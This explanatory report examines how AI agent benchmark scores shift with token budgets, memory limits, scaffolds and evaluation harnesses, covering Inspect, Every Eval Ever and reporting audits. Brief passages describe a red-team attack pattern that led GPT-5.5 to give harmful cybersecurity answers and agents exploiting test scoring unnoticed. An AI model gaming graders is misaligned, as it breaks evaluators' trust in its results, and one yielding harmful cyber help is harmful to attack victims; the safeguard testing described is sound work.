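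The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete with 80% probability. For the strongest models, this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

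AISI has still kept the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold for some of its comparisons, although it accepts that they understate what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Larger budgets also cost more. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10, so 100 tasks with ten runs each would cost about $10,000 per model.

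The same token budget can cost different amounts for different models. At the September 2025 prices listed by Kapoor and colleagues, $30 would buy 400,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 or 3 million from GPT-5. A time limit also favours models whose providers respond quickly.

### The computer can change the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores differed from the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and traces the discrepancy to memory. The software that runs a container has two memory settings, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so exceeding it even briefly ended the run. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary excesses.

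Anthropic tested six settings, from this strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Between the strictest setting and no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by six points. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score changed no more than chance could explain, since most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that had been impossible under the tighter limits.

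One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing many standard Python packages, which under a strict limit uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the calculation from scratch and need very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which AI models do better on the task.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends setting the kill limit above the guaranteed amount (for Terminal-Bench, at about three times the recommended figure). It also recommends treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the set-ups match.

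Access to information can have a larger effect than memory. When the coding-tool company Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Restricting access doesn't fix faulty tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

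### Changing one part at a time in Harbor and olmo-eval

To measure any of these effects, a tester has to change one part of the set-up without changing the others. Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, makes the task, the scaffold and the environment separate components. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task is a folder with an instruction, a description of the environment and a test script, and it doesn't depend on Harbor itself. Developers have already converted many existing benchmarks to this format, and Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* draws its 82 difficult tasks from 54 of them.

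In the commands below, `-d` names the benchmark, `-m` the model, `-a` the scaffold and `--env` the system that runs the containers. Each of the last three commands changes one part of the first:

```
harbor run -d <benchmark> -m <model A> -a terminus-2  --env docker
harbor run -d <benchmark> -m <model B> -a terminus-2  --env docker
harbor run -d <benchmark> -m <model A> -a claude-code --env docker
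harbor run -d <benchmark> -m <model A> -a terminus-2  --env daytona
```

Changing the scaffold can change other test conditions. Terminus-2 runs outside the container and sends commands into it, but Harbor installs most other scaffolds inside, where they use some of the container's memory. Switching from Terminus-2 to Claude Code can therefore leave less memory for the task. Reasoning effort can also change, because each scaffold uses its own default if the tester doesn't set it.

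The fourth command may also change more than the tester intended. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists options for treating a task's memory figure as a guarantee, a ceiling, both or neither. The automatic option leaves the choice to the container provider, so two providers may enforce the same figure differently. Such a difference caused Anthropic's discrepancy. A tester can avoid this by choosing a policy explicitly, and Harbor won't start if the provider doesn't support that policy.

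Ai2 designed olmo-eval mainly for developers who test a model repeatedly during training. The task definition contains the questions and scoring, and a separate configuration contains the scaffold, tools, environment and any grader model. In Ai2's example, a tester runs a question-answering task on the model alone, then adds `--harness search_agent` to the command to give the model a search tool while keeping the questions and scoring the same. Harbor runs every task in a container, while olmo-eval does so only when the task needs one, which saves time and money on simple questions. A tester can also use olmo-eval to run a benchmark that has its own control loop, but the scaffold is then harder to swap because the benchmark keeps that loop.

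The same task file can produce different tests depending on the software that runs it. A sample file from Harbor gives the agent 120 seconds to work, but the add-on that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect ignores this limit, according to Meridian Labs' *Task Format*. So an agent that needs three minutes would fail the task in Harbor but could pass it in Inspect.

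## Is it fair to test every model in the same way?

Researchers disagree about whether to give every model the same scaffold, meaning the tools, instructions and control loop that a model gets while it works. A shared scaffold lets testers attribute differences in scores to the models, but some developers train their models to work in a different one. Both sides accept using the same tasks and scoring rules for every model.

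### The case for a common scaffold

When two models get different scores in different set-ups, the difference may come from the model or the set-up. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. Suppose a model requests a tool but adds a stray comma. A strict scaffold rejects the request, while a lenient one repairs it, so the same output can lead to failure in one and success in the other. Instructions also differ in length. BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, has a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the format of the answer. The prompt in smolagents, Hugging Face's general-purpose scaffold, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a planning procedure.

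Zhu and colleagues want testers to hold the prompt structure, memory, tool-call handling and environment constant, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which keeps the air's density, temperature and speed the same so that only the wing differs between tests. A common scaffold needn't reproduce real products, just as a wind tunnel doesn't reproduce real flight. Companies could keep improving their products, which need a separate test. Zhu and colleagues reject Claude Code and Codex as common scaffolds because testing a rival's model on them would mainly measure how well it works with software built for another company's models.

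They recommend smolagents instead, and point to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) as proof that the approach is practical. But the HAL team used smolagents to build CORE-Agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored far lower on the original CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. The wind-tunnel comparison doesn't hold here, because a model, unlike a wing, can be trained to work with particular software before it is tested.

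### Training a model for one scaffold

Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. A model trained this way in one scaffold gets used to that scaffold's tool names, editing format and error messages. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of such training. In one, agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when the tools changed. In the other, training raised a model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own developer, presumably because the model had less left to learn there.

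The HAL team had planned its leaderboard on the assumption that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected. After the Opus 4.5 result, the team wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that this assumption might no longer hold.

Li and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds that any tester could choose as the common one. Two of the models had these results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

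| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |

Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, which could easily be chance, while GPT's 19-task lead in PI is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between the models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, about three standard errors. So there is good evidence that the gap depends on the scaffold, but much weaker evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

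The logs help to explain such differences. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two benchmarks hung on a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra avoids this by setting its own limit on most commands. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept asking to edit a file without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi worked out a design in OpenHands but made the same faulty request four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Kimi made the mistake of leaving out the text, but OpenHands' rule ended the run, and a score from a single scaffold counts the effects of both as Kimi's performance.

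Tests of whether models follow rules may have the same problem. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking conduct. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The evidence that scaffolds affect the models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

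### Do models work best in their own company's scaffold?

If models performed best in their developers' own scaffolds, testers could run each model in this "native" scaffold. The results are mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

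People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its work by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR used the ordinary GPT-5, and a version trained specifically for Codex might have done better.

Li and colleagues found that Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not do best in Codex on any of them. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, and none of the three GPT-5.6 models did best in Codex. GPT-5.6 Luna did best in Anthropic's Claude Code, with 69.5 points compared with 67.3 in Codex. These gaps are small, and each task had only one run. Yao and colleagues also cite an opposite result from AgencyBench, where proprietary models did best in their native scaffolds.

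Native scaffolds therefore don't reliably show models at their best. They also make it impossible to separate a company's model from its product, which some companies may welcome. *Measuring Model Harness Sensitivity* (onusoz, 2026), a post written after two months of work on benchmarks, accepts that developers train models for particular scaffolds, but argues that it is "very convenient" for companies with proprietary models if everyone treats model and scaffold as inseparable. The HAL team describes a similar advantage for developers, who can train their models to suit their own scaffolds, while outside companies that build scaffolds have to adapt to each new model. The technical argument could still be right, but these commercial interests are a reason to get the evidence from someone who doesn't sell both models and scaffolds.

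OpenAI sells both, and it suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible common scaffold for comparing coding agents. It also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they measure what OpenAI's models can do. Any tester can inspect Codex and keep a fixed version, but that doesn't make it neutral. On 26 multimodal tasks, which involve images or other non-text material, Yao and colleagues got these scores:

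| | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.1 | 72.7 |

OpenAI's model, Sol, leads Kimi by 41 points in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and trails it by 12 in OpenClaw. With so few tasks, the 12-point gap may be chance, but the 41-point gap is hard to explain that way. Codex gave Sol no such advantage on the 274 general tasks, where Sol led Kimi by 4.7 points in Codex and 5.8 in OpenClaw.

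### Three claims and the set-up for each

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 starts from what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Capability: this system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest credible one, with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would choose |
| Comparison: system A does better than system B under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance |
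| Safeguard strength: this system's protections withstand a given kind of attack | The strongest credible attack available to that kind of attacker, within a stated budget |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with GPT-5.5, which did better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) when the scaffold used compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation while keeping the information that the task still needs. An agent that finds a password early on and needs it 200 steps later would have to find it again if the scaffold had dropped the oldest messages instead.

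Leaving out compaction is a mistake when the aim is to measure what GPT-5.5 can do, because the score would be too low. A tester comparing models may leave it out for all of them, but the result then applies only to work without compaction. Adding it for every model is usually better, although some models may be better than others at working from a shortened record.

A safeguard test needs a different set-up because attackers choose their own tools. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found an attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to give harmful cybersecurity answers to all the malicious requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that repeated the pattern throughout a conversation. A test with only ordinary prompts, which GPT-5.5 resists, would have missed this weakness. OpenAI also warns that a test can exaggerate the danger if it gives the attacker an unrealistically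 large budget.

The same idea appears in *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It distinguishes between generating answers and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The guidance doesn't cover agent tests in detail, but the distinction also applies to them. Agents may use different scaffolds, as long as the scorer checks their work in the same way.

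Zhu and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since they require a common scaffold only when comparing models. It is harder to know what to conclude when the choice of common scaffold determines which model scores highest.

### Two models, two scaffolds

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same large set of tasks, with the same scoring and budget. One scaffold is a plain loop, and the other is the work of model B's developer. The success rates are:

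| | Plain scaffold | Developer B's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Model B | 54% | 74% | 64% |
| Average | 58% | 66% | 62% |

To measure how well a model suits a scaffold, Yao and colleagues subtract the model's average and the scaffold's average from the pair's score, then add the overall average. For model B in its developer's scaffold, this gives

74 − 64 − 66 + 62 = 6 points

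In the scaffold from model B's developer, the fit term is +6 points for B and −6 for model A. The signs reverse in the plain scaffold. B leads A by four points on average, so it leads by 16 in its developer's scaffold (4 + 12) and trails by eight in the plain one (4 − 12). With two models and two scaffolds, the ranking reverses whenever twice the size of the fit term is larger than the average lead.

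The table supports some claims and not others:

- "A does better than B in the plain scaffold" is a sound controlled comparison, as is the opposite result for the other scaffold.
- "B can solve at least 74% of these tasks" is a sound capability claim. It sets no upper limit, because another scaffold might do better still.
- "The best system in this test is B in its developer's scaffold" is also sound. It compares whole systems, and a customer who can use only the plain scaffold should still choose A.
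- "B is more capable than A" doesn't follow, because nobody looked for a scaffold that suits A.
- "B is the better model because its average is higher" depends on giving the two scaffolds equal weight. If the plain scaffold counted for 70%, A would lead by 60.8 to 60.0.

The table contains nothing about safeguards, which would need their own test.

### A fixed set of scaffolds

Testers can compromise by running every model in several scaffolds, chosen before they see any results. Terminal-Bench did something similar when it selected difficult tasks for Harbor-Index. It tried each task three times with each of three models in the model's native command-line tool, and three times in the neutral Terminus-2. It kept a task only if at most six of the 18 attempts succeeded, so a task couldn't qualify just because it was hard in one scaffold.

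The set still has to come from somewhere. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, propose a measure of how well one scaffold suits several models. For each model, they divide its score in that scaffold by its best score in any scaffold tested, counting only runs that ended normally with a result that could be scored. They average this share, F, over the benchmarks and then take the geometric mean over M models:

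cross-model fit = 100 × (F_1 × F_2 × … × F_M)^(1/M)

The geometric mean penalizes a scaffold that fails badly with one model. If three models reach 100%, 100% and 30% of their best scores, the fit is 67, although the ordinary average is 77. A scaffold with which each model reaches 75% of its best score gets 75 and ranks higher. The open-source scaffold OpenCode came first on this measure and also had the highest average score in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Adding a new model could change the ranking, since the measure depends on which models and scaffolds the tester includes.

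Testing every model in the same well-chosen scaffold may lower results only slightly on average. Yao and colleagues used one group of tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with a single shared scaffold, the individual choices raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and barely changed the average score. The effect on an individual model can be much larger. On the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 28.6% in openJiuwen and no more than 17.5% in any of the other three scaffolds.

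### Reporting a common and a native score

Publishing two scores for each model is cheaper than testing many scaffolds. Scale Labs used this design to test how well five models could improve other agents' scaffolds, running them both in a shared coding scaffold and in their native ones. onusoz suggests summarizing the difference between the native score, N, and the standard score, S, as

sensitivity = (N − S) / (N + S)

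On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, with CORE-Agent as the standard, GPT-5.4's sensitivity is (94.9 − 51.3) / (94.9 + 51.3), or about 0.30. Claude Opus 4.6's is −0.04 because it scored slightly higher in CORE-Agent. The two original scores are more informative than the ratio, because the ratio is the same for a fall from 80% to 40% as for a fall from 10% to 5%. A model's native score is not necessarily its best, as GPT-6 Astra's results in Codex show.

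### Equal effort on each model

A tester could instead adapt the scaffold to each model, spending the same number of hours or trial runs on each. Epoch AI warns that this risks tuning to the benchmark. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, whatever the settings. If the tester tries ten settings on those tasks and reports the best score, that score will average about 61%, with the extra 11 points due to luck. A company that makes ten attempts would gain this advantage over an equally capable rival that makes one.

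The Network's remedy is to tune on one part of the benchmark and report results only on the rest. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. On a 100-task benchmark, reporting on 25 tasks doubles the standard error, from about five percentage points to ten for a model scoring near 50%. The split is hardly practical for smaller benchmarks, where the error would be even larger.

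Gains from tuning may also disappear on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an automated search for better scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. The search improved scores on the tasks it used, but on unseen tasks Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Total effort can also be unequal even when the tester spends the same ten hours on each model, because a developer may already have spent months fitting its model to its own scaffold.

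### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware and software from the industry group MLCommons, separates results into two divisions. In the closed division, every company must run an equivalent of the same reference model on the same data. In the open division, a company may change or retrain the model, as long as the model still does the same task.

Zhu and colleagues cite MLPerf as a precedent for a common scaffold, saying that every chip runs with the same platform and driver. But MLPerf compares whole systems. Even in the closed division, companies use their own machines and tune their own software. The division fixes the work to be done, so MLPerf is at least as good a precedent for letting developers choose the scaffold.

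Two divisions are still useful for agents. The closed division would specify the scaffold, its version, the environment and the budget. The open division would use the same hidden tasks and scorer but allow any scaffold, provided that the developer disclosed the set-up and its cost. If the plain scaffold were the closed standard in the invented example, A would win the closed division by 62% to 54%, and B would win the open one by 74% to 62%. Both companies could advertise a win, and readers could see which division each had won.

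### How METR changed its test software

A common scaffold will eventually need replacing. Zhu and colleagues propose numbering the versions and not comparing scores directly across them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much work a careful change involves. METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, and enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some very old ones would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

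Because the tasks and the software changed together, METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

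The order of the models stayed the same, but Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times. The confidence intervals are wide, so METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks its scaffold there may have suited them slightly better. On the enlarged set of tasks, o3's time horizon was almost the same in both systems, at 116 and 119 minutes.

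METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller share to the software. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Anyone who compared a new model's score in version 1.1 with GPT-5's old score would have mistaken part of that revision for progress.

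## Must everyone use the same harness, or can results be translated between several?

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, announced in November 2024 that it was replacing its own software with Inspect, and METR later did the same. If enough evaluators follow, they will be able to run each other's tests without rewriting them. The alternative is to keep several harnesses and translate their results into a common format.

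### Apollo Research's move to Inspect

Apollo had built a lightweight harness of its own and run tens of thousands of samples in it. It then tried Inspect for three months. Its announcement, Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, weighs these arguments about switching to open-source software:

| For | Against |
|---|---|
| Evaluators can solve common problems, such as isolating agents securely, once instead of many times | Apollo has less say in basic design decisions |
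| Partners can exchange tests without rewriting them | Software for everyone is more complex than software for one company |
| Teams can compare code and discuss methods in the same terms | New features may take longer, because outside maintainers set the priorities |
| Good open tools help other people to build tests | Moving the old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs |

The argument about exchanging tests came from Apollo's experience of rewriting its tests for partners who used different software, which it had found "quite painful". Its one specific complaint about Inspect's design was that Inspect, unlike Apollo's own harness, did not prioritize type safety, a way of writing code that lets tools catch mismatched data before a run starts.

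The people behind Inspect were a major reason for Apollo's decision. They often answered complex questions within hours, and many of the features Apollo requested were ready by the next morning. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years. JJ Allaire, who led the team at the UK institute, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, but Inspect still gets frequent releases.

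METR now calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built an open-source cloud platform on it. The UK AI Security Institute counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code and reports that other government institutions use it. *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from Arcadia Impact in autumn 2025, lists METR, RAND (a research organization), and CAISI (as the US government's AI testing centre was then called) among the users of the companion library of ready-made tests. These accounts come from Inspect's developer and from maintainers who were raising money. They are good evidence that important evaluators use Inspect, but they don't show how many others have chosen something else.

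### One bug, many users

CAISI based its version of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, on the copy in Inspect Evals, so it did not have to start with the original research code, which is often poor. But an undetected error in the shared copy could have affected tests by two governments, and their scores would still have agreed.

Arcadia Impact, which maintained the library at the time, received detailed feedback from six staff members at the UK institute and two at CAISI. Some users did not trust the shared tests and ran their own checks, repeating work that a shared library is supposed to save. The problems included agents that exploited the scoring without anyone noticing, and badly configured tools. Some tests stopped working when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. Such failures are easy to spot, but other updates to outside software could change a test's behaviour without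 causing a crash.

Suppose any implementation of a benchmark has a 5% chance of containing a serious scoring error. If two laboratories share one implementation, there is a 5% chance that both get wrong scores, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error. If each writes its own, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05², or 0.25%. There is a 9.5% chance that exactly one is wrong, but then their scores will probably differ and they can look for the cause. People discovered the LLaMA 65B discrepancy this way, because the leaderboard and Meta had used different code.

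Two programmers can misread the same unclear instruction, so in practice their errors are not fully independent. A shared implementation may also have a lower error rate, because more people use it and a single fix reaches everyone. Its users still need to compare it occasionally with code someone else wrote.

A shared library also needs people to maintain it. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked to expand from 1.5 to 3.0 full-time-equivalent staff, but its budget allowed only 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly. Individual donors gave $50,000 to help fill the gap, and two of them argued that a larger funder should take over.

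Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the library accepts code only from approved contributors. Other authors can add a test to a public register, with a link to their own implementation. This reduces the central team's work, but each author has to keep their own test working.

### The Every Eval Ever format

Every Eval Ever takes the other route. It is a schema, an agreed list of fields for recording a result, with a public database of results in that form. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates the launch to February 2026. Evaluators can keep their own harnesses and convert the output. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, print a record of which this is a shortened version:

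```
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party",
    "source_organization_name": "Writer, Inc."
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "wasp", "version": "0.3.0"},
  "model_info": {"id": "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GPQA Diamond",
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_id": "accuracy",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "max_score": 1.0
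    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.8434},
    "generation_config": {}
  }]
}
```

Batzner and colleagues divide the schema into five blocks:

- Source metadata covers who produced the result and how. Writer, an AI company, tested another company's model, so this is a third-party result. Moonshot AI's own score would be a first-party one. The block also separates results that someone copied from a paper or leaderboard from those that came directly from a run.
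- Model information identifies the model and how the evaluator reached it, either through a hosted API or with a program on the evaluator's own computers.
- The generation configuration holds settings such as the temperature and token limit. In the printed record it is empty. The schema leaves an unknown setting out instead of filling in a default, which a reader could mistake for the real value.
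- The results block has an entry for each metric, with its scale and direction. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor if it is the share of programs that work. Writer's 0.8434 means that Kimi K2 Thinking got 167 of the 198 questions right.
- Instance-level data, which is optional, goes into a companion file with a line for each question, including the prompt, reply, correct answer and mark. For an agent, the file can contain every message and tool call.

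A separate field names the harness and its version. In the example this is wasp, Writer's own software.

The schema works best for text tests of a single model. It doesn't suit tests in which a second model answers requests the first declines, as Inspect allows with Claude. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer raises the related case of systems that route requests between models. Support for these systems is planned for a more modular version of the schema.

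### Converters and their assumptions

Every Eval Ever has converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval, and contributors have added others for public leaderboards. Much of the work of conversion is finding the right information. HELM spreads a run over as many as five files, and lm-eval often puts the model's settings into a single line of text that the converter has to parse. Sometimes the converter also has to reverse a value, because lm-eval stores whether a higher score is better and Every Eval Ever stores whether a lower one is.

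Some conversions involve a decision about scoring. If an lm-eval log has no numerical mark for a question, the converter enters a zero and counts the answer as wrong. Suppose a model got 80 of 90 marked questions right, and the log has no marks for another ten. The average for the marked questions is 88.9%, but accuracy calculated from the converted file would be 80%. The converter takes the overall score from a different file, so comparing that score with the question-by-question average would reveal the discrepancy.

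### Incomplete and conflicting records

Every Eval Ever requires only a few fields, because a stricter schema that rejected any result without a temperature or token limit would exclude most published results. Researchers can filter out records that are too incomplete for their purpose, and they can count how often information is missing.

The database also keeps conflicting results. LLaMA 65B's different MMLU scores from HELM and lm-eval are both valid records, each with its own identifier and the name of its harness. If someone submitted a third score without naming a harness, the validation software would accept it with a warning.

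Batzner and colleagues also describe a hypothetical dispute in which a contributor copies an agent's score from a leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one, without deciding which run is correct. They don't edit accepted records, because that would change the data behind earlier studies. A correction is a new record with a link to the old one.

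Under this policy, anyone who uses the data has to check a model's scores before averaging them, because the average may count the same benchmark twice or combine results that are not comparable.

### What do the pooled records reveal?

On May 4, 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 source formats. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because the list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, and another entry for "Human".

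IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the cost of reproducing the database at up to $370,000. That estimate assumes about 20 tokens per answer, but reasoning models often write thousands. Reusing old results could therefore save much more, if they contain enough information to be useful.

Evaluation results often don't name the platform that served the model. On average, 27% of rows in each of the 31 formats name it, but only about 2% of all rows do, because the largest sources rarely include it. This omission is serious because the same open model can produce very different results when served by different providers.

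Evaluators who record cost and time as well as accuracy can find differences between scaffolds that accuracy alone would miss. On CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds. The full run cost $111 in Codex and $166 in OpenClaw, and the average task took 378 seconds in Codex and 502 in OpenClaw.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Evaluation Cards combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It also tries to match different names for the same thing, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" don't become two models. On June 4, 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organizations. Reuel and colleagues used it to audit public reporting:

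| Finding | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic field for a rerun is missing | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
| Only one party has reported a score | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of 181 metric groups with scores from several organizations | 51.9% |

The basic fields are the temperature and the token limit, plus the harness, run plan and run limits for agents. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the token limit from 95.6%. No agent result included the run plan or the run limits.

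The 96.5% may overstate how much evaluators leave out, because some recent models do not accept a temperature and a paper may report settings that are missing from the database. But a result with both basic fields may still be impossible to reproduce if it omits the random seed or the hardware, which the audit did not check for.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and independent evaluators, the developers reported none of the basic fields, while the independent evaluators reported an average of 16.6% of them. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Independent checks were therefore scarcer for agents, whose scores depend on more settings.

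The 51.9% figure covers only 181 groups, each with one model, one benchmark and one metric, so it does not mean that half of all AI scores are unreliable. Among all model-benchmark pairs with scores from several organizations, only 7.2% had a gap above the threshold. The two rates use different denominators, and many of those pairs probably had no metric that two organizations both reported.

Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that their threshold ignores sampling variance. On a percentage scale, it flags any gap of more than five points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so two runs whose scores differ by two problems are 6.7 points apart and exceed the threshold. On MMLU's 14,079 questions, a five-point gap is about 700 questions, far too many to attribute to chance.

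Scores can also differ because a model or benchmark was misidentified. When the team checked samples of 200 names, its software had matched 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Even a correct name may be too vague. For "Llama 3.2", Hugging Face has a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact has 61.8%, one of the larger gaps on that benchmark. The name covers models from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may not have tested the same one.

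### What translation cannot repair

Whether anyone can make two converted results comparable depends on what differed and what the evaluators saved:

| Difference between the results | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Unit, such as perplexity per token or per word | Convert the score, if the record includes the length of the text in both units |
| Rule for extracting or marking answers | Score the saved replies again with one rule |
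| Treatment of failed requests | Recalculate the average, if the record separates failures from wrong answers |
| Selection of questions | Compare the models on the questions they share, if there are any |
| Prompt, scaffold, token limit or reasoning effort | Run at least one of the tests again |
| A setting that nobody recorded | Ask the original evaluator, or run both tests again |

Converting results between harnesses can't recover what a model would have written after a different prompt, or the rest of a reply that the harness cut off. Even a complete record of a run can't show whether the developer published its best run and discarded the others. Rerunning the test isn't always possible, because the provider may have retired the model.

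Evaluators don't all have to use the same harness, but they have to agree on the test conditions beforehand. They can also combine the two approaches, as in a proposal from Drupal, the open-source web-publishing project, which matches its test cases to Inspect's task structure and stores the results in the Every Eval Ever format. For a result that will influence a major decision, a second team should write its own implementation of the same test and publish the question-by-question results in the same format, so that anyone can find where the two sets of results differ.

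## Who sets the rules for AI evaluation, and what do they require?

Governments and standards bodies have started to write down the test conditions that evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate. Most of their documents are voluntary, and none requires two companies to run the same test in the same way.

### NIST AI 800-2

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. It contains suggested practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at independent evaluators. It covers three stages: choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

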